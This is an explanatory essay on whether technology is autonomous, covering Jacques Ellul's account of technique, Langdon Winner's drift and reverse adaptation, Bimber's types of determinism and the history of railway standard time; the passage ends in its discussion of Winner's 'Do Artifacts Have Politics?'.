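# Autonomous Technology: Whether Technical Systems Drive Themselves and Make People Adapt

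## What does it mean to call technology autonomous?

Autonomous technology is the thesis that technical systems develop and operate by their own requirements, largely outside human direction. Its best-known advocate is Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and historian of law. The American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, took the idea from Ellul and handled it more cautiously. He used the phrase for any view that technology has slipped out of human control, and he found such views in people as different as the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the biologist René Dubos. He also admitted that the idea is, on the surface at least, "patently bizarre". Machines have no wishes, and engineers, managers and ministers make decisions about them every day. Much of the dispute is therefore about what a sensible person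 could mean by the phrase.

### Technology, technique and system

The word "technology" is itself ambiguous. Winner compared two editions of Webster's dictionary. The older, which he dates to 1909, defined it as systematic knowledge of the industrial arts. The 1961 edition widened it to all the means by which a people supplies itself with the objects of material culture, and Winner thought even that was too narrow for how people used the word in the 1970s. Such a broad meaning risks making the thesis true by definition, because if technology is everything that people make and do, nothing outside it can steer it. Winner's remedy was to use separate terms, with "apparatus" for physical devices, "organization" for factories, bureaucracies and armies, and "network" for large systems that link people and apparatus over long distances. Limiting "technology" to devices and the knowledge needed to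 make and run them at least leaves open whether something outside technology steers it.

Ellul deliberately uses a broader term than "technology", *technique*, which covers every method, mechanical or organisational, that people in any field rationally choose for its efficiency. A filing system or an athlete's training schedule counts as much as a lathe.

A sociotechnical system consists of machines together with the people, organisations, rules and money that keep them working. The historian Thomas Hughes described electricity supply in this way. The lecture notes *Technological Determinism* reproduce his list of its parts, which includes transformers and transmission lines as well as utility companies, investment banks, research programmes, regulatory laws and natural resources. Because this definition counts people as part of the system, someone who thinks that the grid has requirements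 of its own can still accept that people run it. Their claim is that the jobs these people hold leave them little room to run it differently.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Autonomous means self-governing. Winner takes the term from Immanuel Kant, for whom an autonomous will follows laws it gives itself, while a heteronomous will obeys laws from outside. For technology, the outside law can only be human will, so calling technology autonomous is unsettling because it implies that people don't govern it. Ellul thought that human beings lose whatever autonomy technique gains.

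Engineers now also use "autonomous" for a different property. They call an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in many steps it chooses itself) autonomous when it works without a person checking the steps. This describes a single machine in operation, whereas Ellul and Winner were writing about how whole systems of machines and people grow, spread and become hard to abandon. A technology can have either property without the other. A country may be unable to give up its national power grid even if the grid contains no AI agents, while a robot vacuum cleaner can run unsupervised and still be easy to throw out. Longer unsupervised runs by AI agents are therefore not, on their own, evidence for Ellul's view.

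Some of the older objections confuse these meanings. The political theorist George Kateb, in a passage that Winner quotes, scoffed at the idea that machines would develop a will of their own and turn their makers into servants. One can hold the thesis without believing that. Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms economy, raised an objection that is harder to answer: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." He feared that talk of people being controlled by their weapons would draw attention away from the officials who order them. The historian Leo Marx had a similar complaint about the word "technology". "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen", he wrote in a 2010 essay that Schneider quotes with approval in *Technology as "an all-purpose agent of change"*.

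Winner concedes much of this. His worst case is Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the regime he had served. Winner rejects the excuse but finds it significant that Speer's audience could understand it. The best protection against this kind of evasion is probably to state the thesis in terms of what people do.

### Four separate claims

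Stated like that, the thesis falls into four claims:

1. Succession: technical change follows mainly from earlier technical change, because each device or method leaves engineers with new problems and new possibilities to work on.
2. Reshaping: technologies in use change how a society works, including parts of it that their makers never had in view.
3. Adjustment: people alter their aims to suit the means they have, which Winner calls "reverse adaptation".
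4. Loss of control: no person, firm or government can steer the whole.

Any of these can be true while another is false. A king may order a canal for prestige, and the canal may still remake every town along its banks, which is reshaping without succession. Drivers in a traffic jam have lost control, since none of them can do anything about the jam, but they still want to reach the same destinations. Monks might reorganise their day around a new clock and come to value punctuality for its own sake, which changes their aims, but they keep control because they can still vote to remove the clock.

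Evidence divides in the same way. An experiment on people who use a navigation app can show adjustment, but not where the app came from. Cases of several inventors arriving at the same device at about the same time bear on succession. If a government gives up a weapon it could have built, that counts against loss of control, regardless of how the weapons it kept have affected its society. According to MIT (1994), the publisher of the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, historians who study the origins of technologies closely generally find them to be social products, open to democratic control. The finding about origins counts against succession, but less against loss of control, since somebody can deliberately choose to create a technology that nobody can control later.

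### Railway time

The usual story of standard time seems to illustrate all four claims. In that story, railroads needed clocks that agreed so that trains could follow timetables, so they introduced standard time in the United States on 18 November 1883, and everyone else adopted it. Three days later, the *Indianapolis Sentinel* joked that people would now have to marry and die by railroad time, in a piece reprinted in Environment & Society Portal's *The sun will be requested to rise and set by railroad time*.

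The story is perhaps half right. It merges two steps that Bartky (1989) separates in *The Adoption of Standard Time*. Towns had kept time by the sun, which shifts by four minutes for each degree of longitude, or about every 48 miles across the United States. A railway cannot easily run when the time changes from stop to stop. In 1834 the chief engineer of a 136-mile line in South Carolina blamed the irregularity of his trains on the lack of a common time, and the company fixed the problem by placing regulated clocks at six stations. So running trains did lead to a single time for each line.

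Railroads could run without a single time system for the whole country. A superintendent could base his schedule on any clock he liked, whatever neighbouring companies used, and from the 1850s telegraphed orders did more than the timetable to keep trains apart. Just before the railroads adopted standard time in 1883, 316 of them were running on the local times of 49 different cities. In 1873 their managers had rejected a plan for four time zones an hour apart, the same in principle as the one they later adopted, because they thought the inconvenience was too slight to call for action.

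In the intervening years, according to Bartky, scientists pushed for change. Cleveland Abbe, who ran the weather service of the US Signal Service, tried to work out the height of the aurora of 7 April 1874 from the reports of twenty offices and eighty volunteers, but often could not tell what time an observer had meant. The next year he began to press for a uniform time standard. Connecticut fixed a legal time in 1881, and a bill for a national one reached Congress that December. William F. Allen, secretary of the convention at which railroad managers coordinated their schedules, then persuaded the companies to settle the matter before legislators did.

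This history changes the idea of succession but does not refute it. Abbe wanted simultaneous readings because the telegraph had made them useful for forecasting. His volunteers' reports were confused partly because they took the time from station clocks, which no longer kept local time. Earlier technology therefore created the problem, but it did so through weather forecasting, which the timetable story leaves out, and it did not determine what the solution would be or when it would come.

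The episode gives the most support to the idea of reshaping. By early 1884, nearly 600 railroads and most major American cities used the new time. British railways began to adopt a single time in 1840. By 1855, 98 per cent of Britain's public clocks showed Greenwich time, 25 years before it became the legal time.

The evidence for adjustment is weaker. In almost all the large American cities, the clocks moved by a few minutes at most, and Bartky thinks no citizen could have noticed the difference. Resetting a watch also doesn't change what a person wants. Punctuality may be a better example of adjustment. Ships had often waited for a full hold or fair weather, and the Environment & Society Portal argues that fast, regular trains led people to value time more. That would be a change in what people wanted, but the Portal offers it as an interpretation, without measurements to support it.

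The case is evidence against loss of control. Abbe and Allen pushed the change through for reasons we can identify. In the towns where the new time differed greatly from the old, citizens blocked it with no organisation behind them, and two systems ran side by side until the federal government began to legislate in 1918. Most people had no say in the decision. That is a serious complaint, but it is the one Melman makes, and it is about other people rather than technology.

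### Which claims are determinist?

Critics usually attack all of this as technological determinism, a family of claims that technology follows its own course, that it shapes society, or both. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in his contribution to the 1994 collection, found three different ideas under that name. The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the book, summarises them. In the normative sense, people settle every question by efficiency and productivity, and stop asking ethical or political ones. In the law-like sense, which Bimber calls "nomological", technology causes social effects by something like a law, whatever anyone would prefer. The review gives an essay by the economist Robert Heilbroner as the representative case. In the third sense, unintended consequences, technologies have effects that nobody foresaw and nobody can manage.

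Bimber took the words "technological determinism" literally and held that only the law-like sense deserves the name. "Determinism" requires that earlier conditions fix later ones regardless of human will, and "technological" requires that technology do the fixing. In the normative sense, the cause is a culture's attachment to efficiency, which can change. Unintended consequences don't qualify as determinism either, because an outcome can be hard to predict without being bound to happen. They also aren't specific to technology, since laws and wars have unforeseen effects too. Bimber judged that a theory of history strict enough to count as law-like would be implausible, and he recommended dropping the language of determinism from the debate.

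The history of railway time partly supports him. Britain chose one time for the whole country and North America chose zones, but geography may explain the difference, since England and Scotland span 37 minutes of solar time and the United States nearly four hours. Russia does not fit that explanation, because Tsar Alexander III decreed a single time in 1888 for an empire almost nine hours wide, according to the Newberry Library's *Standard Time and Solar Time, 1889*. Railways therefore did not determine whether a country adopted one time or several. Determinist claims tend to look more plausible when they describe the outcome more loosely. The claim that large rail networks bring some form of common time fits all three countries, though three cases are few.

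Bimber's verdict weakens Ellul and Winner less than it might seem to. The idea that people adjust to technology is close to his normative sense of determinism, and the idea that they lose control of it is close to his unintended consequences sense. Both could be true even if history follows no laws. Competition might also produce results that look like the effect of a law, even though somebody chose each step. In a passage that Winner quotes, Heisenberg argues that nations strong in technical science gained the upper hand, so nations with no inclination towards it had to take it up as well. Belief in determinism can have a similar effect, because people who are sure that a course is inevitable will not put much effort into opposing it. The Frailest Thing separates determinism as a fact from determinism as an article of faith, which it was for many Americans in the nineteenth century.

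### Earlier versions

The claims behind the phrase "autonomous technology" are older than the phrase itself. Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill goes with the feudal lord and the steam-mill with the industrial capitalist is the classic short statement of the claim that technology reshapes society, though MacKenzie, in *Marx and the Machine*, calls it historically inaccurate and a misleading guide to what Marx argued at length in *Capital*. Max Weber added the concept of rationalisation, the spread of calculation and formal rules through one institution after another, which *From Essentialism to Constructivism* considers essential to making sense of the last few centuries. Thorstein Veblen argued that daily work with machines trains people's habits of mind. William Ogburn contributed the idea of "cultural lag", the delay before customs and laws catch up with a material change.

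Lewis Mumford described a "megamachine", a machine whose parts are organised human beings, and so shifted attention from devices to command. Martin Heidegger saw modern technology as above all a way of seeing things, such as a river or a forest, as stock to draw on, and he thought that its advance could never be stopped. Herbert Marcuse agreed that a technological kind of reason ran through modern life, but he traced it to class society and so believed that a different society could have a different technology. Heidegger and Marcuse were Ellul's contemporaries more than his forebears, since he published his own account in French in 1954.

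## How does Ellul argue that technique drives itself?

Ellul (1954), in *The Technological Society*, argued that people still develop and use every method but no longer decide which ones. The book attracted little attention in French and reached English readers in 1964, after the novelist Aldous Huxley had recommended it to an American research centre. Ellul defines technique, then adds characteristics of its modern form one by one until very little seems left for anyone to decide.

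### What counts as technique

Ellul counts as technique every method, in any field of human activity, that people have reached by reasoning and that has "absolute efficiency", meaning that no better method is available at their society's stage of development. A swordsmith in Bechuanaland (now Botswana) who followed a method but arrived at the shape of the blade without calculation was performing what Ellul calls a technical operation. The French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan was doing a different kind of work when he tabulated the efficiency of Zulu swords and arrows using modern knowledge of weapons. The "technical phenomenon" begins when people deliberately compare methods and keep the most efficient, and then, having seen what comparison can do, extend it to fields they used to leave to habit or chance. Ellul's examples include shaving, the Normandy landings and the cremation of deportees.

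Ellul's laws apply only to methods chosen in this way. He thinks that until the eighteenth century, techniques were local and spread slowly, and people chose among them for many reasons besides efficiency. A Roman could reject the Empire and live as a hermit. Evidence that ancient or medieval people steered their technology therefore does not contradict him.

### From choice to necessity

Ellul uses the term "automatism" for calculation replacing judgement. He thinks that once someone has measured the results of two methods, nobody really chooses between them, just as nobody chooses whether 4 is greater than 3. For example, once surgeons can perform an operation that used to be impossible, he thinks it is no longer something to choose or decline. People may still seem to decide, but a machine could do the same. A group can keep an older method for moral or personal reasons, but it will lose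 to groups that don't. He thinks, for instance, that only counter-propaganda works against propaganda, and that culture, religion and education are useless against it.

Ellul's surgical example is weaker than it looks. Patients sometimes refuse operations, and surgeons sometimes advise against them, because the treatment that gives a longer life may not give a less painful one. His argument about losing to rivals is separate and probably better, since it holds even if everyone is free to choose.

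Ellul uses the term "self-augmentation" to explain where new methods come from. Thousands of people make small improvements, as they did with the steam engine, and once enough of these accumulate, almost any competent person can take the next step. He says that by 1939 atomic research had reached nearly the same point in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France. One technique also makes others possible, as the internal-combustion engine did for the car and the submarine. Techniques also create problems that require more technique to solve. For example, waste from garbage-disposal units in kitchen sinks pollutes rivers, and bacteria need a great deal of oxygen to break it down. Engineers then have to find a way to oxygenate the water to make it drinkable.

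Ellul draws two laws from this. The law of irreversibility holds that technical progress does not go backwards within a given civilisation, and that procedures disappear only when a whole society collapses. The law applies to techniques as a whole, so a single technique may stall without contradicting it. The law of geometric growth holds that technical progress tends to multiply rather than add up, because each discovery can combine with earlier ones.

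Ellul's reasoning for geometric growth has a gap. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of techniques, which is slower than geometric growth. The number of combinations of every size does roughly double with each technique added, and passes a million at twenty. But most of those combinations are useless, and somebody still has to find the few that work. For a geometric progression, useful discoveries would have to rise in proportion to the stock of existing ones. Ellul's main figure is that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half. Those fifteen doublings are an increase of about 33,000 times in the number of people looking for discoveries, but the figure doesn't measure how much they found.

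The linking of techniques is easiest to follow in textiles. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers use more yarn than spinners could supply. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright's power loom took up the surplus. In Ellul's account, factories then needed finance and transport and drew workers into big cities, where life became intolerable until mass amusements made it tolerable. Somebody had to coordinate all this, so the state acquired techniques of its own, including propaganda to win people's consent. The later links in this chain are weaker. It is easy to see why a shortage of yarn would make a spinning machine valuable, but much less clear that unhappiness in the cities had to lead to cinemas, when shorter hours or better housing might also have helped.

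Ellul argues that the parts of technique depend on one another, a unity he calls "monism". He concludes that nobody can keep the good techniques and drop the bad ones. He thought the atomic bomb was an unavoidable stage on the way to nuclear power because the bomb posed simpler problems. Canada's history can be used to support or dispute this claim, since Canada took part in the wartime bomb project but built power reactors without ever building its own bomb.

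Techniques also spread across the world and into every field of life, which Ellul calls universalism. When France wanted a harbour at Lavera for tankers of more than 30,000 tons, it had to match international requirements for the depth of the channel, the docks and the storage. Without such a harbour, crews had to unload large tankers into small lighters, which added about three dollars to each ton of crude oil. Ellul's example of spread into new fields is politics, which he says Lenin turned from a personal gift into a method that even a mediocre politician could apply. The Lavera example is more convincing because Ellul gives a rough cost for the alternative, which was to keep using lighters.

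The last characteristic is autonomy. Ellul holds that technique now shapes politics, economics and morals without being shaped by them. In his example, a police force works best when no outside rule slows it down, so it seeks independence, and it reaches the highest stage when the legislature makes that independence legal. To be sure of catching criminals, officers need to know what everyone is doing, so surveillance extends to the whole population, though no tyrant planned it. Ellul describes what a police force would need to be as efficient as possible and then assumes that the force will get it, but legislatures sometimes refuse.

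Ellul holds that technique is bound by the laws of physics and biology but not by human preferences. The first mechanised bakeries failed because living dough did not suit the machines. According to the historian Sigfried Giedion, whose account Ellul follows, they eventually succeeded only because people's taste in bread changed. This kind of adjustment became Winner's main subject.

### An environment without feedback

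In *The Technological System* (1980, first published in French in 1977), Ellul thought his earlier account no longer went far enough. He thought people no longer used techniques just for particular jobs and then put them aside, but lived among them, much as their ancestors had lived in nature. His example is Stockholm, where planners had renovated the centre and built new suburbs around efficient public transport. He found the result pleasant but sensed some anxiety there, as if people were wondering what could come after it.

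Ellul uses "system" to mean that each technique has to fit the other techniques before it fits any human need. He borrows an example from Georges Seurat, a French writer on technology. Older factories kept groups of machines in separate workshops with stocks of material between them, so a breakdown in one group did not affect the rest. In newer factories, material flows continuously through a single line of large machines watched from a control room. These factories cost less to run, but one mistake or a strike can do enormous damage, so everyone who works there has to be reliable.

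Ellul argues that this system lacks feedback, which he defines strictly as a correction that goes back to the source of an error. Treating the damage afterwards is only compensation. For the polluted rivers, a purification plant would be compensation, whereas feedback would mean going back to the decision to put garbage down the sink. His examples of missing feedback are cheap housing that France went on building for twenty years after its social effects had become plain, the Concorde airliner, and a waste incinerator at Pau in the south-west. So many decisions and so much equipment depended on each project that nobody could go back to the original decision.

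Ellul thinks technology can probably deal with some of the problems it creates, including pollution, unemployment and population growth, and that the effort to do so pushes it forward. He considers other problems insoluble by technical means, such as ever-growing complexity and the loss of natural rhythms and of moral judgement. Computers might record many of the harmful effects, but the people who would have to carry that information back to the source and act on it have been shaped by the technical system.

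This is one of the more useful ideas in the two books, and one of the easiest to test. It fits Concorde, since Britain and France pressed on with the aircraft long after its commercial prospects had faded. It does not fit DDT or France's large housing estates. Ellul quotes the environmentalist Edward Goldsmith, who argued that anyone trying to eliminate malaria with DDT has to keep using it year after year. But the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and in 1973 the French minister responsible for housing ordered an end to the largest estates. Both decisions came before the book and look like corrections at the source. Ellul could answer that farmers moved to other pesticides and builders to other buildings, so the system as a whole carried on. That may be so, but he offered these as cases in which people could not turn back, and to some extent they did.

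People also need help to bear the strain, and that help comes from further techniques, such as social services, organised leisure and therapy. Ellul had already described this in *The Technological Society*, using the cinema as an example. A man comes home from a clean, well-run workplace with his nerves exhausted. He dreads thinking about a life in which he has decided nothing, so he goes to a film and for an hour or two becomes its hero. Unlike propaganda, which begins with an organiser's decision, amusement begins with the crowd's own need, so it can arise without anyone planning it. The relief makes the work easier to accept and weakens the wish to change it. Lewis (2024), in *Excerpts from Ellul's "Human Techniques," The Technological Society*, highlights Ellul's term for the end point, "total integration", meaning a society that runs without friction.

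The mechanism is plausible, but Ellul illustrates it with an imagined worker. Evidence for it would have to show that people with better amusements or easier access to therapy put up with conditions they would otherwise have resisted, since rest might equally give people the energy to complain.

Describing what technique needs and tolerates invites Melman's objection that only other people can hold people captive. Ellul anticipated this. In a note to *The Technological System*, he explains that phrases such as "technology wants" are shorthand. He says that technicians make the judgements, but the system has formed them so thoroughly that their judgements express it. The main text likewise describes the system as "embodied, of course, in the technicians". Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul* (2023) illustrates the idea with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's saying that the inevitable comes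 to pass through effort. Read this way, Ellul's thesis is about how training and position shape what technicians think reasonable. It holds only if technicians agree with one another far more than they would if they judged freely.

### What could refute the thesis?

An efficient method gets more of some result from less of some resource, so someone must choose which result and which resource to measure before ranking two methods. Ellul half admits this when he writes that there is no choice between technical and other means "if a desired result is stipulated". His comparison with 3 and 4 obscures the difficulty because methods, unlike numbers, usually don't lie on a single scale. At Lavera, the scale was dollars per ton. The housing he condemned was the most economical by builders' standards but a disaster by sociologists'. Industrialists first concentrated their plants and then began to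 disperse them. He treats both moves as gains in efficiency from different points of view, but the calculation can't determine which point of view to take.

Ellul has a fairly good answer, though it changes the claim. In the closing chapter, he says that technicians seeking goals will look for human needs they can calculate and leave everything else to "the sphere of dreams". On this account, the habit of measuring narrows the range of ends, but efficiency does not select them. Researchers could check this, for instance by seeing whether agencies drop goals they find hard to count.

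The breadth of the definition causes more trouble. Mumford had argued that the best organisation would tend to reduce the use of certain machines, and Ellul replied that the best organisation is itself technique. He allows only two possibilities when a state intervenes in a technical field. If it acts for moral or sentimental reasons, the intervention will have no effect or a bad one. If it acts for reasons of political technique, two techniques have combined. He also reports that capitalist firms buy patents to shelve them, and that in 1933 machinery already in use in England's largest glass factory was bought up and destroyed. These cases seem to prove that owners can stop a more efficient method, but Ellul takes the criticism of such practices as a sign that people now regard automatism as right, and he expects capitalism to fall for resisting it.

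Ellul treats protest the same way he treats remedies. He holds that only a technical force can oppose a technical force, so a movement that organises well has adopted technique, and one that does not will fail. If remedies and opposition both count as support for his thesis, it comes close to amounting to the claim that people who get things done use methods that work. That claim is true, but it does not imply that those people could not have wanted something else.

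In his foreword to the 1964 American edition, Ellul names three events that would upset his forecast: a general war that destroyed technological society, a decision by enough people to assert their freedom against it, and an intervention by God. He adds that sociology can take none of them into account. These events bear on his forecast, but a reader can't use them to test his description of the present.

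The individual parts of Ellul's argument are easier to test than the whole. His claim that technique is irreversible would be false if a stable society abandoned a body of methods that were better by its own standards and did not replace them. If groups with the same aims and information kept choosing different methods, that would count against automatism. Ellul also made a kind of dated forecast, that France would resemble the United States in thirty years and China in perhaps eighty, though he did not say how closely.

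A common defence of Ellul is that he was describing a tendency rather than a law. The 1964 foreword supports this, since he calls his forecast a probability that events may prove false and compares himself to a physician who predicts the course of a disease while knowing that the patient may surprise him. But he is much less modest in the 1954 text, where he writes at one point that "no power on earth" can withstand the pressures of technique. To accept the defence, readers therefore have to discount much of what he wrote. A claim about a tendency is also of little use without some idea of what counteracts it and how often that succeeds.

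### Fatalism and freedom

Ellul has been charged with fatalism, that is, with leaving people nothing to do. His closing chapter leaves him open to this charge, since he writes of the technical world that "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided." He rejects the proposed cures, arguing that humanist philosophies have no influence and that the technicians' own solutions only add what he calls "techniques of the second degree".

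Ellul replies in the foreword that the pressures he describes will become inevitable if each person abdicates responsibility and seeks only to adapt and succeed. He wrote the book to wake people up, and he considers becoming aware of a necessity the first act of freedom. He also limits his claim to large groups and long trends, where individual decisions don't show, and he does not deny that people make them.

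This answers the charge only in part. Ellul says that an individual's acts have no influence, here and now, on social, political or economic mechanisms, but that many people acting together could overturn his forecast. The two statements are compatible, but they leave open the important question of how so many people could coordinate. Ellul deliberately offers no solution because he sees "not even a beginning" of one in existing society.

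Ellul's defenders point to his theology. He was a Protestant lay theologian as well as a sociologist, and in books such as *Hope in Time of Abandonment* and *The Ethics of Freedom* he affirmed the freedom and hope that his sociology leaves out. He also thought that freedom had practical consequences, including an ethic of renouncing power. In a passage from *Anarchy and Christianity* (1988) that Autonomies reproduces, he rejects the idea that politics is the only way to act and calls for conscientious objection to all of society's demands, not just military service. This clears him of the charge of telling individuals to give up. It helps his sociology less, because it still doesn't explain how a government or a profession could change course. It gives readers who share his faith a reason for hope, but no evidence about institutions could strengthen or weaken that reason.

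In *The Technological Bluff*, also published in 1988, Ellul paid more attention to how people talk about technology. The bluff is the talk that promises a technical answer to every problem and ignores the drawbacks, which he thought inseparable from the benefits. He also wrote at length about gadgets, waste and absurdity. This is in tension with his 1954 account. If people adopt useless things because of promises, they are not choosing by measured efficiency, and advertisers and officials are more responsible than automatism would suggest.

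## How does Winner argue that people adapt their ends to technical means?

Winner thought that Ellul sometimes wrote as if technique had a soul, and he preferred to treat such language as a placeholder for things that nobody can yet explain. His *Autonomous Technology* replaces Ellul's single force with processes that a historian could trace in particular cases: technological drift, the technological imperative, complexity that defeats understanding, and reverse adaptation.

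### Drift and imperatives

Technological drift is change that results from many technical decisions whose combined effects nobody intended. One of Winner's examples is the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the region for fishing trips. Herders soon adopted the machine because it let them finish the annual roundup in one operation. They no longer had to stay close to their animals in winter, so tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the chase strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles were also expensive to buy and maintain, and many families had to sell their stock and give up herding. A society of near equals very quickly became a hierarchy, which the herders had not chosen.

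Winner uses quotations going back to Solon of Athens to show that people have always acted without knowing all the consequences. He is more interested in effects that somebody could have foreseen, such as rising noise in cities. He thinks people neglect such effects because they expect a new technology to do more than its makers planned, and welcome the surprises as progress. To them, taking precautions would mean asking about the outcomes too early.

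Drift causes difficulty for democracies that rely on interest groups. People who share an interest are supposed to organise and defend it, but those whom a new technology will harm often find out only after it is in place. By then, Winner argues, they can do little except ask for compensation. This argument is more useful than a general warning about side effects because it identifies which institution fails and why. But governments can sometimes still change a technology after it is established. The US Congress ordered deep cuts in car exhaust emissions in 1970, when cars had been widespread for decades.

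The technological imperative concerns what a technology needs before it can work. Winner defines technologies as "structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". Cars need factories, fuel, repair shops and roads. There was no shortage of hearts until surgeons could transplant them. Anyone who wants a result and has chosen a means to it must also supply whatever the means requires. Some governments reorganise work and family life to prepare for industries that have not yet arrived.

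The imperative holds only if a society relies on the technology. In Winner's example, a society that relies on electricity must build as many power plants as it needs. That number depends on how much electricity people use, which prices and better insulation can change. The imperative therefore establishes that there must be some supply, but not how much. More interestingly, Winner observes that people turn the requirement into a moral standard. Anyone who questions it seems malicious or mad, so people stop discussing the choice on which it rests.

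### Complexity that defeats understanding

People can question a requirement only if they understand it. Winner argues that as knowledge grows, each person's share of it shrinks, so everyone has to trust most of the systems they depend on without fully understanding them. Computers make this worse by hiding transactions that clerks used to handle in plain view.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought this did little harm, because nobody needs to see the whole as long as organisations change things in small steps and every important interest has an agency looking after it. Winner replies that this is Adam Smith's invisible hand again, and that nothing guarantees it will stay benevolent when systems become very complex or change quickly. He cites a 1966 evaluation by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which found that the American bombing of North Vietnam had "no measurable direct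 effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. Each part of the organisation could do its job well while the policy failed. Intelligence staff, for example, had carefully counted wrecked bridges and railway tracks but had not worked out how the damage affected the enemy's capacity or will to fight.

In another of Winner's military cases, Kaiser Wilhelm heard on 1 August 1914 that Britain might keep France neutral, and he ordered his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the attack in the west. Moltke answered that it could not be done. A single army corps needed 6,010 railway cars, and the timetables had taken a year to prepare. The historian Barbara Tuchman, from whom Winner takes the story, points to evidence that the army could have changed its plans. If she is right, Moltke's claim was false, but the Kaiser could not check it. Complexity thus lets specialists declare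 that something is technically impossible, and everyone else has to trust them.

### Reverse adaptation

Reverse adaptation is, in Winner's words, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". It reverses the usual picture of tool use, in which a person has an end in mind, picks a tool and judges the result by the original end. Winner describes two ways this happens to individuals. One is that standards from work spread into the rest of life. Speed-reading courses, for example, treat reading as a matter of words per minute, though a slow reader may think more about the book.

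Winner also argues that institutions come to consider only what their instruments can handle. For example, American college entrance tests used multiple-choice questions because computers could mark them. Winner quotes an official of the testing organisation, who said teachers were warning that schools would not value writing if the tests did not require it.

Winner also counts cases where a general wish becomes a need for a particular device, such as when wanting to get around becomes wanting a car. This seems a weaker kind of adaptation, since a commuter who needs a car may still want only to get to work. The tests are closer to a change in ends, because teachers begin to aim at something different. But the teachers may still value writing as much as before and only be responding to what the tests reward. Winner does not clearly separate a change in what people want from a change in what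 they are rewarded for, a distinction that matters for the experiments later researchers have run.

Winner's argument about organisations goes further. In a large system with closely linked parts, a failure in one part can stop the others, so the people who run it plan far ahead and try to control whatever it depends on. The system's purposes are also uncertain, because they come from customers and voters, who may change their minds. The next step is to control those purposes too. Winner often writes that "the system" does this, meaning the sociotechnical system as a whole, which raises the question of who acts in each of his five patterns.

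**Controlling markets.** Winner follows John Kenneth Galbraith, who held that large firms escape the control customers are supposed to have through buying or refusing to buy. The firms take over suppliers and outlets, use their size to set prices, and sign long contracts. Galbraith's examples include General Motors and US Steel. A steelmaker that owns its ore mines no longer has to bargain over ore. These decisions serve identifiable interests, since executives make them and shareholders benefit. Part of the motive is technical, because an idle blast furnace is very expensive. But customers still want what they wanted before and only have less influence, so this is hardly a change of ends. Firms can also lose this control. Two years after the book came out, Chrysler was asking for federal help, partly because buyers had turned to smaller Japanese cars.

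As examples of companies influencing regulators, Winner mentions Standard Oil, which spent millions fighting antipollution laws, and the food companies that the Food and Drug Administration allowed to sell untested additives. Melman's remark that men are captives only of other men fits these cases well. It fits the US Army Corps of Engineers less neatly, because the Corps is a public agency with no shareholders. Yet Winner thought such agencies were the best examples of organisations that write their own instructions. Profit is therefore not essential, since officers with careers in the Corps and members of Congress who want dams in their districts have enough reason to act without it.

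**Seeking a mission.** After landing astronauts on the Moon, NASA needed something else to do, so it proposed a space shuttle, new kinds of aircraft and voyages to Mars. Winner observes that the basic argument was always that the country should not let such a team fall apart. This is the clearest of the five patterns, because the means existed first and people then looked for an end. The interests are identifiable, and include engineers, contractors and cities such as Houston. But the Moon programme gave them a common interest, so a list of beneficiaries would leave out the system's role. However, the argument often failed. NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4 per cent in the mid-1960s to about 1 per cent a decade later. Winner also lists the American supersonic airliner as an instance of this pattern, though Congress had stopped funding it in 1971.

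**Promoting needs.** Firms advertise so that people will want what the firms are equipped to make. Winner says the resulting needs are not autonomous, because the seller helped to create them. He does not call them false, since a person who wants an automatic garage-door opener really does want one. He considers the objection that human needs have always depended on what a society can provide, and answers that deliberate, planned stimulation is now much greater than in any earlier period. That may be true, but he offers no measurements. In these cases, advertisers and the firms that pay them are plainly the ones changing what people want. By contrast, people in a suburb without buses need cars even if nobody persuades them, which is an example of the technological imperative.

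When support for growth weakens, an organisation can find or create a crisis by announcing a threat or a shortage. Winner says that the US Department of Defense was always ready to discover a "gap" in weapons, and that power companies advertised luxury appliances while warning of an energy crisis. He does not accuse such organisations of lying, and he allows that a shortage may be real. They can choose which facts to publicise because outsiders have few other sources. Officials make that choice, so the interest behind it can be identified. This is harder when the defence establishments of two countries each justify their growth by pointing to the other, because new officials on one side would still face the same rival, whatever their own ambitions. The cause may then be military competition more than anything about large technical systems.

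Winner asks whether replacing the people in charge, or their ideology, would make any difference. This is probably the best test of whether "the system" is more than a name for its managers. NASA and the rival defence establishments are stronger examples by this test than advertising is.

Winner does not claim that these patterns are universal. He hypothesises only that they become more important as large systems spread. He suggests that one could test this by measuring how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending reflects reverse adaptation, but he does not try. The patterns also lead him to reject Ellul's expectation that all large systems would end up under the control of a single powerful state, because the state is not a single centre of control if the organisations it regulates can steer its agencies.

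### Do artifacts have politics?

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay first published in 1980, Winner asks whether the design of a device can itself distribute power, and distinguishes two ways it might. First, people can arrange a flexible technology so that it settles a dispute in somebody's favour. Second, some technologies may require particular relations of authority, or at least be strongly compatible with them, however people design the details.

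Winner's example of a deliberate arrangement is Cyrus McCormick II's reaper factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s McCormick was fighting the iron moulders' union, and he spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate. According to the historian Robert Ozanne, on whom Winner relies, the machines made worse castings at a higher cost. McCormick abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone. His decision to buy them counts against Ellul's claim that the most efficient method is adopted automatically.

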